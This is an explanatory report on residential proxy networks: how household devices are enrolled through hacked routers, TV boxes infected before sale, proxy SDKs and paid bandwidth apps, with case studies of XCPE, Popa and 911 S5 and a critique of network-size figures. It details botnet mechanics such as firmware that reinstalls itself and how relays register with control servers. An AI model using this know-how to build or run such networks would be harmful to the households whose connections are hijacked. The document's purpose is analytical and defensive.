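# Residential Proxy Botnets and the Cost of Anonymous Network Access for People and AI Agents

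## What is a residential proxy, and why is a home address worth renting?

A residential proxy is a service that relays a customer's internet traffic through a device on a household internet connection. To the website, the traffic appears to come from a private home, though the person or program behind it may be on another continent. The device can be a phone, a laptop, a router or a cheap television box. The industry calls it an exit node because the relayed traffic leaves for its destination from there. Some owners agreed to the arrangement in exchange for a little money or a free app, but many others don't know that strangers are using their connection. Customers include companies that compare prices and collect web pages, as well as criminals who break into other people's bank accounts.

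### Household addresses and why they pass

Every device on the internet communicates from an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send their replies. Internet providers hold large blocks of these numbers and lend them to subscribers. A home router typically negotiates a lease on an address, as Strowes explains in an article for RIPE Labs, and the lease is usually not permanent. Under IPv4, the older addressing system, a home normally gets one public address, which the router shares among everything in the house, according to *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025). A laptop, a doorbell and an infected television box under one roof therefore look like a single number from outside. (IPv6, the successor, has room to give each device a public address of its own.)

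How long a household keeps its IP address depends mostly on the provider. *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change* (Padmanabhan, Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2016) tracked measuring devices that volunteers around the world had plugged into their home networks. Of the 2,272 devices with changeable addresses, 8.5% got a new one every 24 hours and 5.4% every week. Others got a new one only after a power cut or network failure. Another 3,073 devices in the original sample kept the same address throughout. The volunteers were disproportionately European and technical, so these shares are a rough guide to households in general.

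Website operators use a visitor's IP address as an easy first filter, although it proves nothing about who is using it. They rely on scores and labels that the industry calls IP reputation. Data-centre addresses, which are registered to hosting companies, score badly. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining residential proxy* that data-centre ranges are publicly listed and easy to classify, and that websites routinely block them. Few people shop or read the news from a rented server, so an operator who blocks a hosting company loses almost no customers.

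Blocking a household or mobile address can shut out people other than the abuser. A household address may pass to another family next week, and many people may share a mobile address at the same time. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that all cellular traffic in Mali comes from addresses that very many users share. Websites are therefore reluctant to block these addresses, and that reluctance is what residential proxy customers pay for.

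### The path of one request

Suppose a customer in Lisbon wants an online shop to treat her as a visitor from Ohio. Her software sends its request to the gateway, the proxy operator's server that assigns customers' traffic to exit nodes. She also specifies a location, which can be as narrow as a city, according to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public warning from March 2026. The gateway selects an online device in Ohio and forwards the request to it, and the device opens a connection to the shop. The shop's reply goes to the house in Ohio, then to the gateway, then to Lisbon.

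Each party along the way has a different piece of the picture:

| Party | What it can observe |
|---|---|
| Proxy operator, at the gateway | The customer's account and incoming address, the exit node, the destination |
| Exit node | The gateway and the destination, but not the customer's address |
| Household's internet provider | Traffic between the home and the gateway, and between the home and the shop |
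| Shop | The household's public address |

If the customer's connection to the shop is encrypted, as most web connections now are, the operator and the exit node ordinarily cannot read the contents, but they can still see which site she visited and how much data moved. Only the operator can see both the address the request came from and the site it went to, and that address may belong to a reseller or another relay rather than to the customer.

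For the 2024 measurement study *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, researchers ran both the customer's software and the destination website. They sent 58.5 million small requests through two commercial services and recorded the exit nodes' public addresses at the website's server, collecting about 2.1 million distinct addresses.

An investigator who follows the shop's logs will first reach the family in Ohio. Comcast's *ResProxies what hasn't been herd yet* compares the arrangement to a forged return address on an envelope. CableLabs (2024), the cable industry's research body, warns that the authorities may pursue a subscriber who knew nothing about it.

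Customers can also choose how long to keep an address. In rotating mode, the gateway supplies a new one for every request, which suits anyone collecting thousands of unrelated pages. A logged-in account that jumps between towns from one click to the next looks stolen, so operators also sell "sticky" sessions that hold one address, commonly for between one minute and two hours by Rijo's account. Rotation defeats limits on the number of attempts per address. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* observes that each address in a pool may send just one malicious request a day, mixed in with the household's own traffic. The company, which sells bot detection, reported in August 2025 that leading web firewalls were catching under 10% of the requests in some of these attacks.

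### An address without a computer

The home device contributes an address and some bandwidth, and operators mostly bill by the gigabyte. The customer's own software runs elsewhere, on a laptop or a rented server, so even a television box with little computing power makes a good exit node. Renting ten thousand exit nodes gives a customer a great deal of network presence, meaning the ability to send and receive traffic from addresses that other services accept. It provides no compute, meaning the processors and memory on which a program runs.

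This separation holds for the usual product, but it could weaken. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies* expects some operators to replace simple relays with software that carries out tasks on the home device itself, such as guessing passwords or collecting web pages, and reports that some providers in East Asia already work this way. These are light, repetitive jobs, though, and a set-top box that can do them still can't replace a server that can run a large AI model.

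### What customers use them for

Residential proxies have lawful uses because websites show different things to different visitors. A retailer can use one to see the price a competitor shows shoppers in another city, and an advertiser can check that an ad it paid for appears there. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) adds general web collection and gathering data for AI, and Comcast mentions privacy and journalism.

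Criminals also use residential proxies to pass as ordinary home users. The FBI's list of criminal uses includes logging in to a stolen bank account from an address in the victim's city, so that the bank is less likely to flag the login. Password guessers spread their attempts over many addresses to get around lockouts. Others open fake accounts in bulk or buy more concert tickets than the limit per customer allows. The proxy relays these requests the same way it relays a price check, and nothing in a relayed request shows whether its purpose is criminal.

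*Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*, a report by the security firm Synthient, which tracks proxy software, is the most detailed recent attempt to determine how much of the traffic is criminal. In May 2026 the firm observed proxies contacting about 9.2 million distinct domains and subdomains. It then examined Popa, a large botnet, which is a set of devices controlled remotely without their owners' informed agreement. Video streaming and media made up 41.0% of the domains that Popa's traffic targeted, and advertising made up 9.3%. Synthient attributes most of the advertising share to fraud. It infers, with only "moderate confidence", that much of the streaming share is scraping, automated activity and attempts to log in with stolen passwords.

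Synthient concludes that most of the traffic it observed serves abuse and that operators overstate demand from AI companies, though it accepts that AI brings significant revenue into the business. This conclusion calls for caution because Synthient concentrates on providers it considers high-risk, and a visit to a streaming site can be a lawful scrape or the use of a hijacked subscription. The mix of traffic also changes over time. In February, traffic from IPIDEA, a very large network that Google had disrupted the month before, was heavily weighted towards advertising fraud, password attempts and attacks on other devices in the same home. Synthient attributes the difference to the influence of individual high-paying clients.

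Other estimates are no more precise. SecurityBrief's *hCaptcha report finds most residential proxy use fuels cybercrime* (2025) reports that hCaptcha puts criminal activity at 30% to 95%, depending on the network. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, quotes Google's researchers calling the networks "overwhelmingly misused". Corrons and Rubín's employer, the antivirus company Gen, blocked 20.8 million attacks associated with these networks between January and mid-September 2026, with phishing the largest category, but the share of traffic that is abusive can't be calculated without a count of the rest. Nearly all of these observers sell protection against the traffic they are measuring. It seems safe to say that abuse is a large part of the business and dominates some networks, but a single percentage for the whole market would be a guess.

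### Why a million addresses are not a million devices

Proxy operators advertise the size of their networks by number of IP addresses, and police and researchers often count the same way because server logs contain IP addresses. But a household's IP address changes over time, so one device can be counted many times.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 homes each contain one infected device and get a new address every week. An observer would count little more than 1,000 addresses on any given day, but up to 4,000 over four weeks and up to 52,000 (1,000 × 52) over a year, with no new infections. The four-week and yearly totals are maximums because a provider may reuse addresses. If addresses changed daily, the yearly maximum would be 365,000. If they changed weekly but half of the homes kept the same address all year, it would be 26,500 (500 + 500 × 52).

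Torpig, a botnet built to steal bank details, is the classic case of a botnet with far more addresses than machines. For ten days in early 2009, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues controlled the server that its infected machines reported to, as they describe in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*. Each machine sent an identifier derived from its hard disk, so the researchers could count machines and addresses separately. They found 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 addresses, nearly seven addresses per machine. The ratio was 2.90 in the United States and 13.35 in Germany, because German providers changed addresses far more often. One machine went through 694 addresses in the ten days. The gap widened over time because more than three quarters of the machines had appeared within 48 hours, while new addresses kept arriving at a steady rate.

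Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected machines, because several machines behind one router share an address and count as one. In a subset of the Torpig machines on private networks, Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 9,336 machines behind only 2,753 addresses. Across the whole botnet, though, changing addresses inflated the count much more than shared addresses reduced it.

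Later counts show the same pattern. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 881,616 addresses for one botnet of household devices and 919,518 for another over eight months, though they averaged only about 14,000 and 17,000 bots a day. Part of that gap is real turnover, as owners replace or restart devices and new ones are infected. In December 2025, XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reported 2.7 million addresses in three days from Kimwolf, a botnet of Android television boxes used mainly for proxying, with a one-day peak of 1.83 million. XLab warned that 2.7 million was not a count of devices, but still estimated that there were more than 1.8 million because it had captured only part of the botnet's control system.

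The Torpig ratios may be too high for today. CAIDA's *Supplemental data for "DynamIPs"*, covering 2015 to 2019, shows that households with both IPv4 and IPv6 tend to keep their addresses longer, and IPv6 has spread since. Adding up the pools of competing operators also counts some homes more than once, because operators often sell access to the same homes. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found 46% of residential proxy addresses in more than one provider's pool at the same time.

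### The figure of 20 million American connections

In June 2026 the Digital Citizens Alliance (2026), a US non-profit, announced that illicit actors were exploiting more than 20 million American internet connections. Its press release variously describes the connections as "being exploited", "exposed to exploitation" and "part of" residential proxy networks. In a later local television story, *Compromised connection*, this became a claim that cybercriminals abroad were exploiting all 20 million every year. These claims differ because a home can be part of a proxy network without any criminal ever having used it, for example when its owner knowingly sells bandwidth to a price-comparison firm.

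The estimate counts "IP connections", and the release does not explain how the group arrived at it. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, describes the figure as annual and gives some of the work behind the report. With the security firm risk3sixty, the group examined seven proxy providers, linked 80% of the connections to residential addresses, and found fraud warnings on 85%. Over 30 days, the group tracked 26 million unique residential IP addresses, nearly half of them in several providers' pools. Counting unique addresses avoids double-counting between pools, but a home that appears under several addresses is still counted more than once. The fraud warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an address can keep a bad score from its previous holder.

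As a rough check, the release also reports more than 2 billion connected devices in American homes and about 17 per home, which implies about 118 million homes. If each of the 20 million connections were a separate household, one home in six would be in a proxy network. That is high but conceivable, since 17.2% of US respondents in Corrons and Rubín's survey said they used an app that pays for spare bandwidth. But only 8.8% could correctly say how residential proxies work, so many may have misunderstood the question. Corrons and Rubín's software found about 56,000 active US users of identifiable proxy programs. That count is a very incomplete minimum, because it covers only Windows computers that the company protects and leaves out phones, televisions and routers.

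Dividing 20 million by Torpig's American ratio of 2.90 addresses per device gives about 7 million devices. A full year of address changes would lower this estimate, while slower turnover and shared addresses would raise it, so the calculation mainly shows how uncertain the figure is. The 20 million is plausible as a rough count of American addresses that pass through proxy pools in a year, but there is little support for it as a count of hijacked homes.

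The difference between devices and addresses matters to anyone hoping to shrink these networks, because owners can repair or replace only the devices. In the invented example, securing 100 of the 1,000 devices would remove a tenth of the connections available on any evening, but the remaining 900 could still use 46,800 addresses over the year. An anonymous customer pays for connections that work when needed. That customer may be a person or an autonomous agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without someone approving each one. How would that customer's costs change if proxy operators could enrol fewer home devices?

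## How do home devices end up in proxy networks?

Home devices enter proxy networks by four main routes. An intruder can break into a router over the internet, or a manufacturer can ship a television box with malicious software already installed. An app maker can include a proxy SDK, which is ready-made code that turns the user's device into an exit node and earns the app maker money. An owner can also knowingly install an app that pays for spare bandwidth. These routes overlap because the same proxy company's code can run with the owner's agreement in one home and without it in another.

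### Routers hacked over the internet

A home router is easy to reach because it sits between the household and the public internet. Attackers run programs that scan internet addresses for router models with known security flaws. When a program finds one, it exploits the flaw and installs malware, which connects to the attackers' server and relays whatever traffic the server sends. The owner doesn't have to click on anything and usually notices nothing, since the connection keeps working.

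The attackers profit by renting out the hacked routers directly or by supplying them to a proxy company. In 2024, the operators of a botnet called Ngioweb were using a new set of exploits to find vulnerable devices and selling access to infected ones for under $1.50 a day, according to *Ngioweb Remains Active 7 Years Later* (Vicklund, 2024). More than three quarters of the victims were customers of home internet providers. The malware had barely changed in seven years, which suggests that its operators could easily find unpatched devices. SocksEscort, a proxy service that police dismantled in March 2026, had used 369,000 hacked routers and other connected devices since 2020, according to *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* (Santos).

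Some botnet operators move into the proxy business from other crimes. The Aisuru botnet was notorious for attacks that flooded networks with traffic. In October 2025, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported that its controllers had updated the malware to make hijacked devices easier to rent to proxy services. The attacks had drawn attention from American and European authorities, and relaying a few web requests is much less conspicuous.

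Owners may learn that their device is compromised only when an investigator contacts them. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes a case that began with a small amount of login activity. With the customer's permission, investigators examined a compromised device made by the networking company Zyxel, and this led them to the botnet operators' working files.

### Television boxes infected before sale

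A cheap Android television box can join a botnet before its owner has watched anything on it. The security firm HUMAN uncovered and partly disrupted one such botnet, Badbox 2.0, which involved more than a million low-cost devices in 222 countries and affected Brazil the most, according to OffSeq's *Threat Intelligence Disruption*. Four main criminal groups made money from it by selling proxy access and committing advertising fraud. The devices ran the open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without Google's approval.

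According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), the malicious code reached these devices in three ways. Some boxes already contained it when they left the factory. Others downloaded it from the criminals' server the first time the owner switched them on. On the rest, the owner unknowingly installed it with an app from an unofficial app store. A box that downloads its malware at first start-up can pass an inspection before sale because it may not contain anything harmful yet.

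### The XCPE case

Google's certification doesn't guarantee that a device is safe either. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that the week before, it and industry partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) notes that some of the boxes were certified models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that a manufacturer, Videostrong Technology Co., deliberately built and ran the botnet for profit.

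Videostrong, which is based in China, also designs and builds devices that other companies can sell under their own names, so a buyer may never have heard of it. One affected brand was MECOOL, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Synthient took apart a MECOOL box, sold by the publicly traded Chinese company Skyworth Technology, and concluded that it contained Videostrong's malware. Google also found the malware on karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care.

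Videostrong put the core component in the firmware, the built-in software that a box needs to run. The component loaded its malicious code only after the first start-up, which let the boxes pass Google's certification tests, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), a summary of Google's findings. Google has since changed its review process. Once running, the component fetched its settings from a server and kept a connection open for commands, which let the operators install apps silently, capture the screen and enter keystrokes. The malware also switched off the Android feature that checks apps for threats. If an owner deleted the component, the box reinstalled it from a separate storage area at the next restart.

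Videostrong made its money by selling other criminal businesses, which Google calls affiliates, access to its TV boxes. It loaded their software onto the boxes, which then relayed strangers' traffic, downloaded more malware or generated fake ad views (Rijo, 2026, *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*). Google found as many as three proxy SDKs on a single box. Installing several makes commercial sense because each can earn money from the same internet connection.

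Code from many proxy companies ended up on the boxes. Krebs on Security names AppSalt, also known as Honeygain, owned by Oxylabs of Lithuania, and NetNut, owned by Alarum Technologies of Israel. Others in Google's report include EarnFM, Traffmonetizer, Jaguar, Linkfog, BMW/IPWeb and GaGaNode. Ben Brundage, the founder of Synthient, adds Grass. Oxylabs did not respond to Krebs on Security's request for comment.

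Finding a company's SDK on a hijacked box doesn't prove the company knew it was there. Someone could pose as an ordinary app maker to get the SDK, then install it on other people's boxes. But a proxy company that sells connections through those boxes profits even if it doesn't know they were hijacked.

Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the botnet. It cut ties with Videostrong and banned it and any future subsidiaries from building certified Android devices. Japan's National Police Agency and several security firms took part in the operation. Google also disrupted the affiliates' control domains, which it expects to cut off at least 10 million more compromised devices. These are mostly different devices, because the affiliates also spread their software through other channels. Brundage called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

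Owners still have the boxes they bought, and as of 8 November Google had published no removal steps for them, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes*.

### Popa, a relay that other malware installs

On some infected television boxes, one program takes over the device and another relays traffic. Vo1d, a large botnet of Android boxes closely associated with Badbox 2.0, takes over the device and can then install Popa, the relay software behind the botnet whose traffic Synthient examined. Qurium (2026), which hosts websites for media organisations, began investigating after about 1.35 million addresses connected to one of its clients' sites in May 2026 to copy its pages. Qurium describes Popa as a communications layer that registers a device, maintains a long-lasting encrypted connection and opens tunnels on demand, which are channels for relayed traffic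 inside that connection.

Popa starts by contacting one of a few domains written into the software. A server there returns the address of a second server, where the device registers and begins to receive proxy requests. Because the second address isn't written into the software, the operators can move devices to new servers without changing anything on the boxes. Popa labels each piece of data with its type and length, which lets several tunnels share one connection. Qurium found close to 5,000 samples of the software, which used 46 control domains and more than 300 servers behind them.

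Popa also reaches devices without Vo1d. Synthient describes it as an Android SDK that ships inside streaming and utility apps. Qurium found Popa in dozens of pirate streaming apps and in a Windows program for downloading torrents. Qurium also found it in versions of SmartTube, a popular open-source video player, that were released over about five months in 2025 after someone had compromised the code. Popa includes functions for obtaining the user's consent, but Qurium found that the software never calls them.

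Researchers and NetNut disagree about who runs and profits from Popa. Qurium traced an early control domain to NinjaTech, a company founded by Moishi Kramer, who is now an executive at NetNut. In Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026), Kramer says NinjaTech sold and licensed the code years ago and that it was designed to require users' consent. He says neither he nor NetNut runs the current infrastructure. Alarum rejects the term "botnet" and says the SDKs share bandwidth without compromising the device. The FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut in July 2026.

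Kramer's account of the design is compatible with Qurium's analysis, because software can include a consent function that no one uses. Synthient has stronger evidence against NetNut. It observed traffic from NetNut's customers leaving devices that run Popa. NetNut could have bought this capacity from someone else, so the traffic doesn't show who operates the servers, but it does show that NetNut's business benefited from those devices.

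### Apps that contain a proxy SDK

Apps that show a clock or a fish tank are poor places for advertisements because people want a quiet screen. The maker of such an app can add a proxy SDK to earn money from the user's internet connection instead. The proxy company pays the maker and gets another address to sell, while the user gets a free app with fewer ads or none. Users' awareness of this arrangement varies widely, and those who installed the free VPNs that supplied addresses to 911 S5 did not know about it.

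Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a residential proxy SDK works. The security firm and an independent researcher known as Buchodi took apart the iPhone version of Bright Data's SDK and recorded 30 days of its traffic. Bright Data says it runs the world's largest residential proxy network.

When the app opens, the SDK downloads its settings, which include limits on battery, processor and data use. It then connects to Bright Data's server, which assigns the device an identifier. The device has to start this connection because home routers normally block incoming ones. The SDK keeps the connection open and regularly reports the device's battery, network and workload status. When a customer's job comes in and the device is suitable, the server sends it instructions through the open connection. The device then contacts the website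 from the household's IP address and sends back the result.

The SDK relayed traffic only when the device was "idle". Its settings counted a phone as idle if the battery was at 20% or more and the processor and memory were not too busy, even when the owner was reading the screen or making a call. On iPhones, the relayed traffic also bypassed any VPN the owner had switched on. Bright Data called the bypass a bug and said it was fixing it.

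The amount of traffic is also disputed. Include Security reported that the settings allowed up to 200 GB a month over Wi-Fi, but the consent screen of one television app, Petflix, told users that Bright Data would use their connection "occasionally". In Techopedia's *Smart Televisions Loan Residential Bandwidth to AI Data-Scraping Projects*, Bright Data replies that 200 GB is a theoretical maximum, that average use is 50 MB a day, and that only three devices had exceeded 100 GB in the previous 30 days. Both companies can be right, since a limit of 200 GB is consistent with a much lower average.

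An average of 50 MB a day comes to about 1.5 GB a month, less than 1% of the limit. At $3 per gigabyte, which Santos gives as a typical price for residential proxy traffic, an average device would bring in about $4.50 a month for the proxy company and the app maker to share. The business therefore needs a very large number of devices. Televisions suit it well because they are always plugged in, have fast connections and rarely get security checks.

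Include Security has weaker evidence about televisions than about phones. It found several makers of television apps on a public list of Bright Data's partners, but being listed shows only that an integration may have existed at some point. For *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (2026), Sutter's firm, Spur, examined the apps themselves. It unpacked 6,038 LG and Samsung television apps and searched their files for traces of known SDKs from Bright Data, Massive and Oxylabs. It found traces in 2,058 apps, or 34.1%. The rate was 42.5% for LG and 26.9% for Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps*.

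Spur's method provides good evidence that the apps contain the code. It could miss SDKs that Spur doesn't know about, and it can't show how many televisions were relaying traffic, because it counts an app that nobody installs the same as a popular one and some users decline to share their connection. In nearly a fifth of the cases (383 of 2,058), the listed publisher was Bright Data, Honeygain or an account using a similar name. Sutter argues that many of these games and screensavers exist mainly to run the SDK. A month after his study, LG said it would suspend apps that turn its televisions into always-on proxies, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

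An exit node is also inside the home network, so it may be able to reach printers, cameras and the router's settings page. The Kimwolf botnet spread through this kind of access. Spur found that Bright Data's SDK contained a list of private addresses it would not contact, but found no comparable list in the Massive and Honeygain samples it examined. Oxylabs responded that it blocks such access both on its servers and in the SDK, and that updates can take time to reach televisions.

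### How researchers tell one SDK from another

An app's name seldom shows which company's SDK it contains, so researchers look for markers in the code, such as the names of the SDK's components or text the SDK sends to its server. Not every app still has them. Clark, Guan and Liao (2026), in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, found a marker in only 19% of their Oxylabs apps, most of which earlier researchers had identified from network traffic.

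They therefore tested whether the structure of the code could identify the company. Their program takes an Android app apart and draws two kinds of graph, which are networks of points joined by arrows. One shows the possible paths through each function, and the other shows which functions call which. Each point starts with a label that describes the code there. The program then calculates a new label for each point from its own label and those of its neighbours, and does this twice. It condenses the counts of all the labels into a list of 2,048 numbers. Apps with similar code get similar lists, and a statistical model learns which patterns go with which company.

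Clark and colleagues tried this on 3,781 apps with SDKs from eight providers, including Popa. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of each provider's apps that the model finds with the share of its attributions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.950 when no code file appeared in both the training and the test apps. The score fell to 0.722 when the researchers also kept related versions of the same host app in the same set, so the model had partly been matching near-copies of apps in its training data. A simpler method, based on the system functions an app calls and the network addresses it contains, scored 0.951 and 0.786 on the same two tests, so the graphs added little.

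The model is also unreliable for scanning an app store. At a setting that caught 95% of the known proxy apps, it wrongly assigned a provider to 5.2% of 4,887 ordinary apps from Google Play. If one app in a thousand contained a proxy SDK, a scan of 100,000 apps would catch 95 of the 100 proxy apps but also flag about 5,200 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. When trained without a particular provider's apps, the model caught between 0.5% and 53% of them at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary apps. Clark and colleagues recommend using the results only to choose apps for closer inspection.

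Some apps also can't be correctly assigned to just one provider. The researchers set aside 41 app versions that contained SDKs from two to four providers. One app for football fixtures had SDKs from four, so four proxy businesses could have been selling the same household's connection.

### Apps that pay owners to share

With paid sharing, the device's owner installs the proxy software on purpose and gets a share of the revenue. In *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues describe a chain from the user's device through a bandwidth broker and a proxy provider to the final customer. The owner deals only with the broker, which is the app's maker, and has no practical way to find out who is using the connection or for what.

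Software from a service that pays its users can turn up on devices whose owners never signed up. Grass rewards people with a digital token for their unused bandwidth, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Abuse Residential Proxy Networks to Hide Malicious Traffic*. Researchers have seen Grass's software on Superbox television boxes, though its founder denies any connection with Superbox. If someone else installed the software before the box was sold, they could collect the reward while the household supplied the internet connection. A proxy company that wants to exclude such devices has to check how each one joined, because they may run the same software as devices whose owners signed up.

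### The dispute over consent

Bright Data argues that consent separates a legitimate proxy network from a criminal one. Its chief executive, Or Lenchner, said that owners "understood what they were saying yes to". The company told Techopedia that its consent request appears on a separate screen with two clearly labelled buttons, and that people who decline can still use the full app. Those who accept can opt out later in two steps. If parental controls are on, the screen never appears and the device never joins. In its reply to The Hacker News (2026), Bright Data added that its SDK contacts only approved websites and collects no browsing history, and it pointed to outside audits, including one by PwC.

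Other companies make a similar case. Massive told Spur that it verifies its customers and their business purposes. It once let device owners choose how much of their connection to share, but some shared so much that their own internet slowed down, and then blamed the product. Massive now lets owners only turn sharing on or off. Oxylabs said it accepts only approved apps and pays for independent security tests.

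Critics doubt that a screen like this gives people enough information. Include Security points out that a legal document is hard to read with the arrow keys of a television remote. The prompts that Sutter examined appeared only once, and the relaying could continue after the user closed the app. A child or a guest could press the button for the whole household, and Bright Data's parental controls help only in homes that use them.

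The two sides agree on most of what the software does but disagree about how much an owner must understand for consent to count. In a survey by Corrons and Rubín, few Americans could say how residential proxies work, which supports the critics. After an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their home. But the survey wasn't of people who had just read a consent screen, so it doesn't test any company's. People who express concern in a survey may also accept the trade for a free game. A better test would be to ask users, right after they press "accept", what they think will happen next.

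The wording of the consent screen makes no difference for hijacked devices. Nobody asked the owners of the XCPE boxes for permission, and Popa's consent functions never ran. Proxy companies can write a clear request and require app makers to show it, but they also need to detect when somebody has installed the code without showing it. In their replies, the companies say more about the consent screen and vetting customers than about how they check where each device came from.

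### How much does each route supply?

There is no sound estimate of each route's share of the supply. The most ambitious attempt to measure any part of it is a study by Santos, of the security firm Bitsight. For 55 days from 19 January 2026, his team collected about 53 million exit node addresses from 30 proxy services and compared them with the addresses that contacted Bitsight's sinkholes. A sinkhole is a server that researchers run at a domain malware once used for its instructions, so they can identify infected devices that contact it. Between 14% and 21% of the exit nodes matched, and Santos gives 20% as the baseline. Over the whole period, 15% of distinct addresses matched.

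This doesn't prove that malware enrolled 20% of exit nodes, because Bitsight matched IP addresses, and all the devices in a home usually share one. A laptop whose owner sells bandwidth could be the exit node while an infected television box in the same home contacts the sinkhole. Santos acknowledges that the malware he detected may not be the program relaying traffic. He also chose the 30 services from more than 150 because they were known for weak customer checks, so the result may not apply to the rest of the market.

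The true figure for these services could also be higher than 20%. Bitsight counted a match only if the infected device contacted a sinkhole within the same 24 hours, and it can't detect malware that doesn't use domains Bitsight controls. The remaining 80% may therefore include many devices whose owners didn't consent.

On 25 January, the day before Google disrupted IPIDEA, Bitsight found 302,238 Vo1d infections among the network's exit nodes. That was 55% of all the Vo1d infections Bitsight observed worldwide, far more than one would expect if infected boxes merely happened to share homes with willing participants. Santos estimates that infected devices made up nearly half of IPIDEA's network. His main evidence is that related malware infected more than 3 million devices a day, while the network peaked at 2.8 million exit nodes. There were clearly enough infected devices to make up half the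 network, but these figures don't show how many of them were part of it.

Figures for the individual routes can't be combined into shares either, because each counts something different:

| Route | Available figure | Why it can't be turned into a share |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked routers | 369,000 devices behind SocksEscort (Santos) | One network's total since 2020, including some devices that aren't routers |
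| Infected before sale | More than 1.3 million XCPE boxes (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | One botnet, and possibly an undercount |
| Proxy SDKs | 34.1% of 6,038 smart-TV apps (Sutter) | Counts apps, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Paid sharing | 17.2% of US survey respondents (Corrons and Rubín) | Relies on people who mostly didn't understand the technology |

On Windows computers, Corrons and Rubín found about 1.47 million active users of software associated with Bright Data, 664,000 for Hola and 474,000 for NetNut, which together made up roughly 94% of the total. They grouped users by proxy company, so we can't tell from the counts how many owners chose the program, accepted it along with something else or never knew about it.

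Demand from AI companies may be changing how proxy networks get their devices. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that the legitimate supply of home connections has not kept up with this demand, which would give operators a reason to accept devices of doubtful origin. Millions of television boxes are infected, but nobody has shown whether they supply more of the market than the phones, computers and televisions whose owners pressed "accept".

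## What did the 911 S5 case show?

911 S5 was a residential proxy service that sold connections through other people's Windows computers from 2014 until July 2022. Many of the owners had chosen to install a free VPN, a program that hides a user's IP address by sending traffic through another server. American prosecutors say these owners didn't know that the program also let strangers use their connections. The service closed suddenly, so the case gives some idea of what customers do when a very large supplier disappears.

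### How the network grew

*United States v. Wang* (2023), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment, gives the fullest account of the early years. Prosecutors allege that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, began developing the malware with others as early as 2011 and launched 911 S5 in about 2014. The group gave away VPN programs under names such as ProxyGate, MaskVPN and DewVPN. Each program installed a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling the computer, that kept working after a restart. The VPNs largely worked as advertised (Krebs on Security, 2024), so owners had little reason to remove them.

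Wang also allegedly hid the software in pirated programs and used pay-per-install services. In these schemes, a developer pays middlemen to get a program onto a certain number of computers, and the middlemen hide it inside other downloads. Krebs on Security (2022) traced one scheme, which paid more for computers in Europe, Canada and the United States, to an email address associated with Wang. It also linked that address to websites offering fake video player updates. 911 denied any connection with these sites and said that its partners' terms of use explained how the network worked.

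By July 2022, researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada had counted about 120,000 computers for rent on 911 S5. The security firm Spur counted nearly 200,000, of which more than 42,000 were in the United States. Some of the computers were inside universities, defence contractors and government networks, probably in part because people take their own laptops to work. One package gave customers 150 proxies for $28, or about 19 cents each.

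911 had also grown because its rivals closed. VIP72, a 15-year-old competitor that used hacked computers, shut down in August 2021, and LuxSocks followed in January 2022. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs on Security that 911's customer numbers "skyrocketed" afterwards.

### Closure and return

Krebs on Security published its investigation on 18 July 2022. Within hours, 911 stopped accepting new customers and payments, and on 28 July it shut down permanently. According to Krebs on Security (2022), 911 said that an intruder had tampered with customers' balances and then destroyed its data and backups. This account comes from 911 itself, and a hack was a convenient explanation for closing so soon after the investigation.

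The closure did not help the people whose computers 911 had been renting out. Almost a year later, prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the backdoors were still in place and that someone could turn the computers into a new proxy service at any time.

In *CloudRouter*, a February 2024 report for Spur, Sean S. wrote that 911 was back under a new name. CloudRouter's Windows program looked the same as 911's and sent requests to identical paths on the server. To find the source of its addresses, he searched the web for phrases from MaskVPN's licence agreement and found the same wording in another free VPN, PaladinVPN. When he ran PaladinVPN on his own machine, his address appeared for sale on CloudRouter almost immediately.

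Spur was tracking about 140,000 CloudRouter addresses by then. Sean S. doubted that a single VPN program could have supplied them all, but he couldn't identify the other sources. Computers left over from 911 S5 are an obvious candidate, though he offers no evidence that they were a source.

The authorities already knew about CloudRouter. A grand jury had returned the indictment under seal in May 2023, and it lists the web domains of both CloudRouter and PaladinVPN among the property the government wanted to seize. CloudRouter therefore stayed in business for at least a year after prosecutors had connected it to Wang, while they prepared an operation in several countries. Singapore's police had been working on the case with their American counterparts since August 2022, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese national arrested in S’pore for creating malware* (2024).

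### The arrest and the court proceedings

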